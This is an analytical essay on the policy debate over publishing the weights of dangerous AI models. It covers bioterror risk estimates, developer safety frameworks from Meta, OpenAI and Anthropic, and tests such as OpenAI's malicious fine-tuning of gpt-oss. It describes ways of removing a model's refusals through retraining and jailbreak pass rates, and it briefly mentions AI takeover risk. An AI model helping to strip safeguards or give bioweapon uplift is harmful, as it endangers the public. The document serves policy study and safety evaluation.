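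The writers most willing to tolerate publication past a danger line do not campaign for open weights. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten is neutral about them and reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander would still let supporters try to make open weights work, because these may determine whether people in an economy built on AI are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". For bioterrorism, the most worrying misuse, Alexander expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would prompt governments to act before a catastrophic one. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small attack might never come.

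Ryan Greenblatt also accepted publishing some models past a danger line, but not those that could greatly speed up AI research or survive on their own. Those abilities might also be the ones that give a model's holder a decisive advantage.

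## The case for withholding dangerous weights

People can support withholding dangerous weights without wanting to ban open models. On July 27, 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. But he wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release.

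### One test for open and closed models

In the statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open models would be useless. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to conquer or repress people, which it can do whether or not it publishes any weights. Amodei also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and accepts that open models may be riskier in this respect, but the ban would not stop a terrorist from downloading one. Amodei would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require the tests.

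Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also at risk from them.

The same test would be harder for open models to pass. Anthropic (2026) suggested in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, that a government agency might act when reviewers find a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A hosted model's filters and monitoring would count in its favour, but a downloaded model has neither. The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models, or in extreme cases restrict access to models already in use. It could not restrict access to weights that people had already downloaded, so it would have good reason to refuse an open release where it might allow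 a hosted one. These tests would probably create a ceiling on open weights, although Amodei does not propose one.

The ceiling would not apply to every developer, because the framework covers only those that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company could publish a dangerous model without testing it. Anthropic recognises that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

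### Why biology may favour attackers

The signatories of the July open letter held that wide access to AI helps defenders. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

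In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that mass killing requires both ability and motive, and that few people have both. Someone who can make a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but it lacked the expertise to succeed with anthrax and Ebola. A model that could coach an untrained person through the whole process, over weeks or months, would put biological weapons within reach of many more people who want to kill.

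The attacker also has an advantage once the pathogen is loose. It spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and get a vaccine or treatment to huge numbers of people. If everyone has the same model, it may help defenders design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defence might keep up with enough investment. The argument is therefore a much better reason to limit what open models can do in biology than in software.

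Amodei considers several objections. One is that companies that make DNA to order could refuse dangerous requests, but US federal law does not require them to screen orders, and 36 of 38 suppliers in an MIT study fulfilled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu. Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would want to attack this way. A pathogen may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people, and an attack takes months of patient work. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes possible, but he considers reluctance a weak protection when a single attacker might kill millions.

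Governments could reduce the attacker's advantage with better detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and faster vaccine development. Anthropic wants governments to start now because these defences take years to build. Developers may also find ways to make open models safer. Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as one promising approach.

Withholding dangerous weights protects people only if other developers withhold theirs too. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises Amodei's reliance on guardrails, because many companies that publish open models include few.

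### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, from June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the biological danger of open-weight models. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt estimated that open models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had it.

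Most of those deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is only 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. A small chance of something much worse could also make up the difference, since a 0.01% yearly chance of a pandemic that killed 700 million people would add 70,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt says that much of the risk comes from rare, very deadly events, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, but he does not show how these add up to his total.

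Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a more explicit model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning the attack. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to make a virus rose from 89,000 to 981,000. In a second scenario, AI or other tools also helped attackers discover new viruses.

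| Estimate | Added chance of an epidemic per year | Deaths in such an epidemic | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | a little over 0.1 percentage points | about 30 million, sometimes far more | about 100,000 |
| Righetti, known viruses | 0.9 points | 2.5 million | 12,000 |
| Righetti, new viruses as well | 1.15 points | 10 million | 50,000 |

Multiplying 0.9% by 2.5 million gives 22,500. Righetti's figure is lower, at 12,000, apparently because it is based on the median of many simulated results, which a few enormous epidemics hardly affect. Righetti expects attacks to cause epidemics much more often than Greenblatt does, but expects each epidemic to kill far fewer people. Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with total expected deaths in the first scenario ranging from about 1,000 to 305,000 a year. Greenblatt's figure is higher than Righetti's central estimates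 but well within that range.

Withholding weights might prevent many of these deaths. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so some of the reduction may come from the screening rather than from withholding weights.

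Greenblatt still thought that publishing models at this level would probably do more good than harm. He valued the lives lost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were worth that much. But he thought open models could reduce a larger danger later on, by letting outside researchers retrain and examine them and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thought that takeover and other causes might kill 20% of humanity in expectation.

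An expected loss of 20% of the world's 8 billion people is 1.6 billion deaths. If a year of open publication caused 100,000 deaths, it would therefore only have to reduce the later expected deaths by one part in 16,000 to prevent as many as it caused. But an equally small increase would add another 100,000 deaths, and Greenblatt admits that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. His conclusion depends on the benefit to safety being larger than this effect, which nobody has measured.

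A commenter on the post argued that the benefit to safety research was smaller than Greenblatt thought, because safety researchers had hardly used the full-size models of the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could withhold their largest models and still provide most of what researchers need. Greenblatt also thought open weights would matter much less if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

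For these reasons, Greenblatt would not campaign for publication, and he thought a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He would have preferred to leave the decision to an impartial and legitimate body, such as an informed citizens' assembly. But he advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against publication either. He wanted companies that did publish to remove virology data from training, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to support better screening of DNA orders.

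Greenblatt argued for withholding models that could speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times or survive on their own, and was less certain about those that could greatly accelerate bioweapons research. A company with a 1.5-fold speedup would make 18 months of algorithmic progress in a year. If it withheld the model, it could keep using it while open developers could not, so its lead might grow. Greenblatt did not discuss this, and his only comment about concentrated power was that greater public awareness of AI would reduce the risk of people using it to carry out a coup. Awareness might lead people to demand safeguards in time, but it would not give them a model as capable as the plotters' model.

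### Tiers of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (September 2026), by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, proposes a general rule for withholding weights. Tier 1 models are for learning, and anyone may download them anonymously. Tier 2 models are for research and business. The weaker ones might have open weights, while the stronger ones might require users to register and accept monitoring. Tier 3 models are at or near the frontier. Vetted organisations could use them under recorded, revocable agreements, but developers would never publish the weights.

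An independent body would rate each model from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The model's tier would be the highest of the four ratings, so a moderately capable assistant might still belong in Tier 3 if it could acquire resources and run other AI agents by itself. Toh and Jain also express the rule as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is how widely people may use a model, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The limit B falls as capability (C), autonomy (A) and the stakes (D) rise, and increases with demonstrated safety (S). B reaches zero at a maximum capability, beyond which nobody should build a model.

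Supporters of withholding the most dangerous models argue mainly that tests of a published model don't cover the versions other people make from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier models "concentrates capability in fewer hands". They think a broad Tier 2 and Tier 3 access for vetted researchers and auditors would manage this problem but not remove it. But their formula limits only how widely a developer shares a model. If a company keeps a model entirely to itself, X is close to zero, so the company complies at any capability below the maximum, whatever it does with the model. The intended uses of Tier 3 include defence and finance, so many of the vetted organisations would already be powerful. People who wanted a frontier model to protect themselves from their own government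 might need approval from a body that the government runs.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, suggests that developers might eventually make some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. If those users kept their own copies, the developer could not cut them off, so they would be a better check on its power than customers of a hosted model. But each copy would add to the risk of a leak. The paper proposes this arrangement to reduce misuse and does not discuss the power of developers that withhold their weights.

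### Amodei on the power of the holder

In his July statement, Amodei says almost nothing about the power that closed models give American developers, but he writes a good deal about it in his essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks AI companies among the main threats to freedom, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could, for example, use their products to brainwash users.

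Amodei worries about small actors causing destruction and large ones seizing power. A weak group can cause a catastrophe if attack is much easier than defence, but seizing power requires more strength than everyone else combined. Withholding weights keeps dangerous abilities from weak groups, but large actors still have them. Amodei also argues that countering AI-powered repression requires comparably powerful AI, and that people without it would find their rulers very hard to overthrow. If he is right, ordinary people could not protect themselves with open models that were far behind.

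In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and called for checks on both. He also proposed giving anyone facing regulatory or legal action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A hosted model could provide this without publishing dangerous weights. But that same month the government had Fable 5 switched off for everyone, so the right would need protection from the government it was meant to restrain.

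David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, replied to Amodei in August that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks was objecting to a federal regulator, which he thought would delay new models and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. But Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public without any such regulator, and blocking one would not require a company to publish its weights.

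## What developers have promised to do with dangerous weights

The argument that open weights fail as a check on power at the highest levels of capability depends on the leading developers withholding their dangerous models, and their public promises are one reason to expect that they will. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to produce safety frameworks. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them. Meta signed, although it was then the leading American publisher of open weights.

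The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. The companies promised to protect proprietary or unreleased weights, but the commitments do not forbid releasing them.

### Meta's rule of February 2025

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to carry out the Seoul promise. Meta (2025) began with outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as an AI system carrying out every step of a break-in to a fully patched corporate network, or small groups with little skill making known biological weapons. It then described "threat scenarios", ways people might cause each outcome, and sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out those scenarios.

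A model was "moderate" if it gave no significant help with any scenario, and Meta could release it. A "high" model gave significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario. Meta would not release it, but would limit access to a core research team and try to reduce the risk to moderate. A "critical" model would "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way that Meta could not mitigate. Meta would stop developing it until it found adequate safeguards.

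Meta counted publishing weights as a form of release, so its ban on releasing models rated "high" risk covered open weights. According to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main point of Meta's framework is that the company would keep a dangerous model's weights private, though it might still sell access through an API. The commentary also describes the commitment as "very high-level" and the thresholds for cyberattacks as very high.

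The definitions left large gaps for a company that was not in the lead. The framework covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a model somewhat behind OpenAI's best could fall outside it however dangerous it was. A model "uniquely enabled" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without it, so once a competitor had released something with the same ability, a later model from Meta could hardly qualify as critical. The outcomes also had to be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already produce them, and Meta did not exclude other companies' AI from those tools. Meta could therefore have published increasingly dangerous models without breaking its promise, as long as another company had already released models with the same abilities.

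### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta replaced this document on April 7, 2026, with version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The company called it "more rigorous" in a post the next day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The main changes were these:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to set a new high in a risk area, those likely to equal a model Meta already considers dangerous, and those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
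| "High" risk | Gives significant help with a threat scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to a scenario if deployed |
| Response to "high" | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| "Critical" risk | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Could substantially contribute to a scenario during development, or would uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
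| Response to "critical" | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Continue development only with safeguards in place |
| Who decides on release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

In the change log, Meta recorded that its response to "high" went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its response to "critical" from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The rule on release changed less than the labels did. In 2025 Meta could already release a "high" model after reducing its risk to moderate, and in 2026 it still had to reduce the risk first. The change matters more at "critical", where Meta's first response is no longer to stop development. Its table of thresholds allows development of these models to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the explanation below the table requires safeguards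 that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Other changes made the rule stricter. To "substantially contribute" to a harm, a model need only be a material factor in it, a much lower bar than being indispensable. The 10²⁶ figure brings very large models under the rule even when they trail the competition. Meta also redefined "net new" to mean an outcome that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI, so a danger from Meta's model can count as new even if a competitor's model already poses it. But Meta still defines uplift studies, the experiments that measure how much a model helps people, in a way that lets the comparison group use existing AI models. If those models are already dangerous, a new one will seem to add little.

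Version 2 also deals with open weights more directly. Meta rates a model's hacking ability for a particular kind of deployment, so the same model could be "moderate" as a hosted service and "high" as a download. Meta assumes that attackers will try to jailbreak a hosted model, and that they can also retrain an open one. To estimate the most that anyone could get out of an open model, it promises to train the model in the dangerous subject. If Meta opens a model it previously kept closed, it has to update its safety report.

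Some of the tests are still lenient. Meta provisionally rates a model "high" if it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking puzzles in any category, with ten tries at each, and will not deploy it until it has taken harder tests. One of Meta's examples of a "high" result on the harder tests is a model that breaks into a realistic corporate network without setting off any alerts. A model that got in but set off an alert would not fit that example, though many real victims would not notice the alert in time.

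The criteria for biology are less suited to open release. When a model is above "moderate", Meta wants evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. The illustrative standard is that the model responds safely to at least 80% of the questions in the BioTIER test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack. That is a weak standard for published weights, because users can remove the refusals altogether. Meta reserves the right to demand more when the way it deploys a model increases the risk.

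By October 2026 Meta had renamed the framework again, as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It was the third name in twenty months.

### Theft protection as a rule against publication

A framework can prevent a developer from publishing weights even if it doesn't mention open weights. Most of the American frameworks require stronger security against theft as models become more dangerous. A developer that has promised to keep criminals from copying a model would defeat the purpose of that promise by publishing its weights, because anyone could then download them.

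This reasoning applies to version 2 of Meta's framework, but the wording leaves a loophole. Meta assigns the risk level before it adds any safeguards, and at "high" it requires access controls and protection against theft. A model that reaches an operational threshold also needs mitigations "throughout the model lifecycle". Nobody can guarantee that for a model running on strangers' computers, so on a strict reading Meta can never publish a model initially rated "high". On a looser reading, Meta can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, judge that the remaining risk is moderate, and publish it, because at "moderate" the security measures depend on how Meta plans to deploy the model.

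OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for those that could open up new ones. A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, including security controls for the weights, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI does not prohibit releasing weights at any level, but mentions it as a change in deployment that may call for a fresh assessment. OpenAI followed this approach when it tested gpt-oss.

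Anthropic relied more heavily on security. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, one threshold was the ability to give significant help with weapons of mass destruction to people with basic technical training. A model that crossed it needed filters and monitoring against misuse, and enough security to stop most thieves other than the best-resourced states. Another threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher at the company. Crossing that one mainly required tighter security, because the danger was that someone else would get the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. The security rules were written to prevent theft, but a developer following them could not publish the weights of a model above either threshold.

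Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and recommends a degree of security for each. When a model reaches one of these levels, internal safety councils review the company's response. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the framework that tight security can slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities. The company publishes weights for its smaller Gemma models and keeps its leading Gemini models closed, so the recommendations have mattered most to date for models it had no plans to publish.

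xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set out its thresholds in August 2025 largely as test scores. It wanted its models to answer fewer than one in twenty of the requests it had restricted, and wanted enough security to keep a motivated thief without state backing from stealing critical information about them. A few days later it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. A refusal rate is a poor standard for a release like that.

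Security rules make it hard for a company to publish a model's weights while it rates the model as dangerous, but they do not specify how long that rating should last. The company might change its mind because defences have improved or because similar models have become easy to download, and it would then lose its reason for protecting the weights.

### How firmly the promises bind

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do not match them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. Google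 DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Under these clauses, the assumption that the leading developers will withhold dangerous models depends on nobody else publishing one. If any developer does, the leaders gain a reason to relax their own rules, since releasing a similar model would then add little risk. A single foreign release could therefore lead to several American ones. No company would be obliged to publish, however, and the clauses give no reason to publish a model more dangerous than those already available, so whoever had the strongest model could still withhold it.

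The companies can also rewrite their promises. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude some of the hardest threats, including sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, the third version of its policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. These changes loosened the security rules from which an outsider might infer a ban on publishing weights, but they did not make Anthropic more likely to publish, because its business depends on selling access to closed models.

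Anthropic's and Meta's revisions show that a change to a framework can loosen one part of the rule and tighten another. Meta dropped the flat wording "Do not release" but adopted a lower threshold for acting and tests that account for people retraining open models. Version 2 of Meta's framework is probably stricter about weights than the version it replaced, unless Meta treats refusal training as enough to bring an open model down to "moderate".

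A few executives make that judgment. In 2025 Meta acknowledged that evaluations could not yet measure definitively how much a model helped an attacker, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. Version 2 includes more numbers, but the Chief AI Officer, who runs Meta's AI effort and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, can approve a release. At the "critical" risk level, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It may also count the cost of running a model as a barrier to misuse, which would make a very large open model easier to approve.

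Outsiders have gained some power to enforce the frameworks. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Version 2 of Meta's framework, from three months later, includes protection for whistleblowers, reports to the authorities on internal use, and a promise to give reasons for revisions. The law makes it riskier for a company to break its framework, though a $1 million fine would mean little to Meta. Companies also still write their own frameworks, so a developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model could amend its framework first and give its reasons.

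The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, but Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption "stops exactly where frontier models start". A company that publishes a frontier model therefore has to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, as a closed developer would, though it may still publish.

### Meta's change of course

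Meta's releases in 2026 are the best available test of how much the promises matter, because no other large American developer had been as committed to open weights. Meta launched its open Llama models in February 2023. Version 2 of its framework is dated April 7, 2026. The next day, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

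In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta assessed only the closed release, and judged the remaining risk acceptable for a model deployed within Meta AI, its own assistant. But Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed. *Life After Llama* describes Meta investing in what its products needed, such as image understanding for billions of people with cameras, and preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. A company can hardly charge much for access to a model that its competitors can host themselves.

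The next version came closer to the threshold. Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 9, 2026) that it could not rule out that the model without safeguards was "high" risk in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model, but did not publish the weights.

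A month later Meta turned back towards open weights. On August 10 it released a family of small models called Muse Glimmer, which run on a laptop, and said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support.

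Zuckerberg gave a different reason in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and finds it inherently problematic to say that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. This is almost the full political version of the counterweight claim, but his company's own framework might require it to withhold the models that would matter most.

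Meta kept the August promise on October 15 by releasing Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by some margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release.

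Meta's announcement did not state how the company had rated Muse Spark Open before adding safeguards. That rating would show how the framework works in practice. Three months earlier, Meta could not rule out "high" risk for Muse Spark 1.1. If Muse Spark Open was also "high" at first, Meta relied on training that users can undo and followed the looser reading of its security rules. If it was not, then either the open model was less capable in the dangerous subjects than its predecessor or better tests had cleared it, and the framework may have worked as intended. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

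The cost of running the model would have been a weak safeguard. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. Meta advertised that two high-end Apple desktop computers could run it.

Three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta released two models that it described in *Muse Wonder* (2026) as its most capable yet. It offered them through its API and to subscribers of its coding service, but kept them proprietary. Alexandr Wang, its Chief AI Officer, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would open the weights.

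Decisions by Meta and OpenAI support the view that commercial interest can lead companies to keep weights closed even where their written promises to withhold them are weak. Meta's framework would have allowed it to publish any model whose risk it judged moderate after safeguards, yet it sold its best models and gave away an older one. OpenAI had likewise kept its best model closed when it published gpt-oss. Both companies could keep their best models closed without finding them dangerous.

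But a company that withholds a model for commercial reasons may publish it once it has something better to sell. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model in August and an open download by October. If other developers follow this pattern, open models will become more capable as the frontier advances. Keeping open models below a fixed level of capability requires developers to keep withholding dangerous models after they lose their commercial value. So far, Meta has not visibly had to do this under its framework.

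## Whether tests can tell when a model is too dangerous to publish

A promise to withhold dangerous weights works only if the developer can tell which weights are dangerous. A developer can test a hosted model much as customers will use it, but before publishing weights, it has to predict how other people will modify the model.

### Testing what outsiders could make

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain. A model that knows the answer but refuses to give it gets the same score as one that doesn't know. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, scored about zero on a set of questions about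 biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and gave it more training in biology, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

Most people who would misuse a model could not retrain it themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Z.ai and Concordia AI in November 2026, describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. But a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result online for ordinary users to download. A developer that mainly fears misuse by novices therefore still has to test what experts could do to the model.

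Z.ai and Concordia AI want a lower danger line for open models, since these lack the host's safeguards. Suppose those safeguards block 19 out of 20 dangerous requests. A hosted model that could help with 40% of such requests would then help with only 2%. An open model without safeguards would be equally dangerous if it could help with 2% of them, and more dangerous if its availability encouraged more people to try.

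The framework gives no figure for how much lower the line should be. Under it, companies should weigh a model's extractable abilities, its likely users and where they will run it against society's capacity to withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable once hospitals have better cybersecurity. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. It recommends full publication only for green-zone models and a restricted or staged release for yellow-zone models.

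### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, OpenAI tried to find out the most harm anyone could do with the larger of its two versions. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods, and called this "malicious fine-tuning".

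OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, which did little harm to its other abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity puzzles. They did not train a version for AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was too far below the threshold for a little more training to matter.

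The researchers wanted to know whether either version came close to the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. In biology, that meant giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared the retrained models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both subjects, and with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares the biology scores with those of human experts:

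| Biology test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Lower |

The retrained model scored within about a point of o3 on the first test and lower on the other two. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. On professional-level cybersecurity puzzles, it scored three points below o3, and none of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them.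 An attacker searching public code could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed.

These results supported releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach High in either subject, even after the retraining. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download.

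Outsiders cannot easily check the first conclusion. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI's judgment that a model of this kind was below High therefore depended heavily on the fourth test, in which models look for errors in published procedures. When METR asked what scores would count as High, OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI had also been treating one of its closed systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology since July.

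The second conclusion is stronger because the researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss. They probably underestimated what attackers could get from the Chinese models, and so overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

OpenAI changed its tests in response to outside advice, acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from METR and other reviewers. But it had limited METR to proposals that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

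### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, the American AI company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. The model has 975 billion weights, and even a compressed copy needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Two weeks later, the company released *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which divides the decision to publish into two questions. "Is the model safe?" covers what harm the model could do without its safeguards and how easily people could use it. "Is the ecosystem ready?" covers the defences against that harm, such as whether organisations can repair their software early and detect attacks in progress.

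Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling and gave four outside organisations early access to the model. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested for general misuse and how the model treats vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also trained versions of Inkling to reveal its worst-case abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

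The general scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) make this plausible. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer work, well below the 82.7% of GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. But the card includes no scores for weapons or hacking ability, so it provides less evidence about those dangers than OpenAI had published for gpt-oss.

The question about society's readiness had little influence on Inkling's release. Because the model was behind the frontier, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether it would make existing risks worse, and published the weights on the first day. For more dangerous models, the company suggests releasing in stages. Defenders would get early access, then vetted users could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and the public could use a monitored service. The developer would publish the weights last, and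 only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, starting with vetted security partners and publishing the full weights after its safety evaluations.

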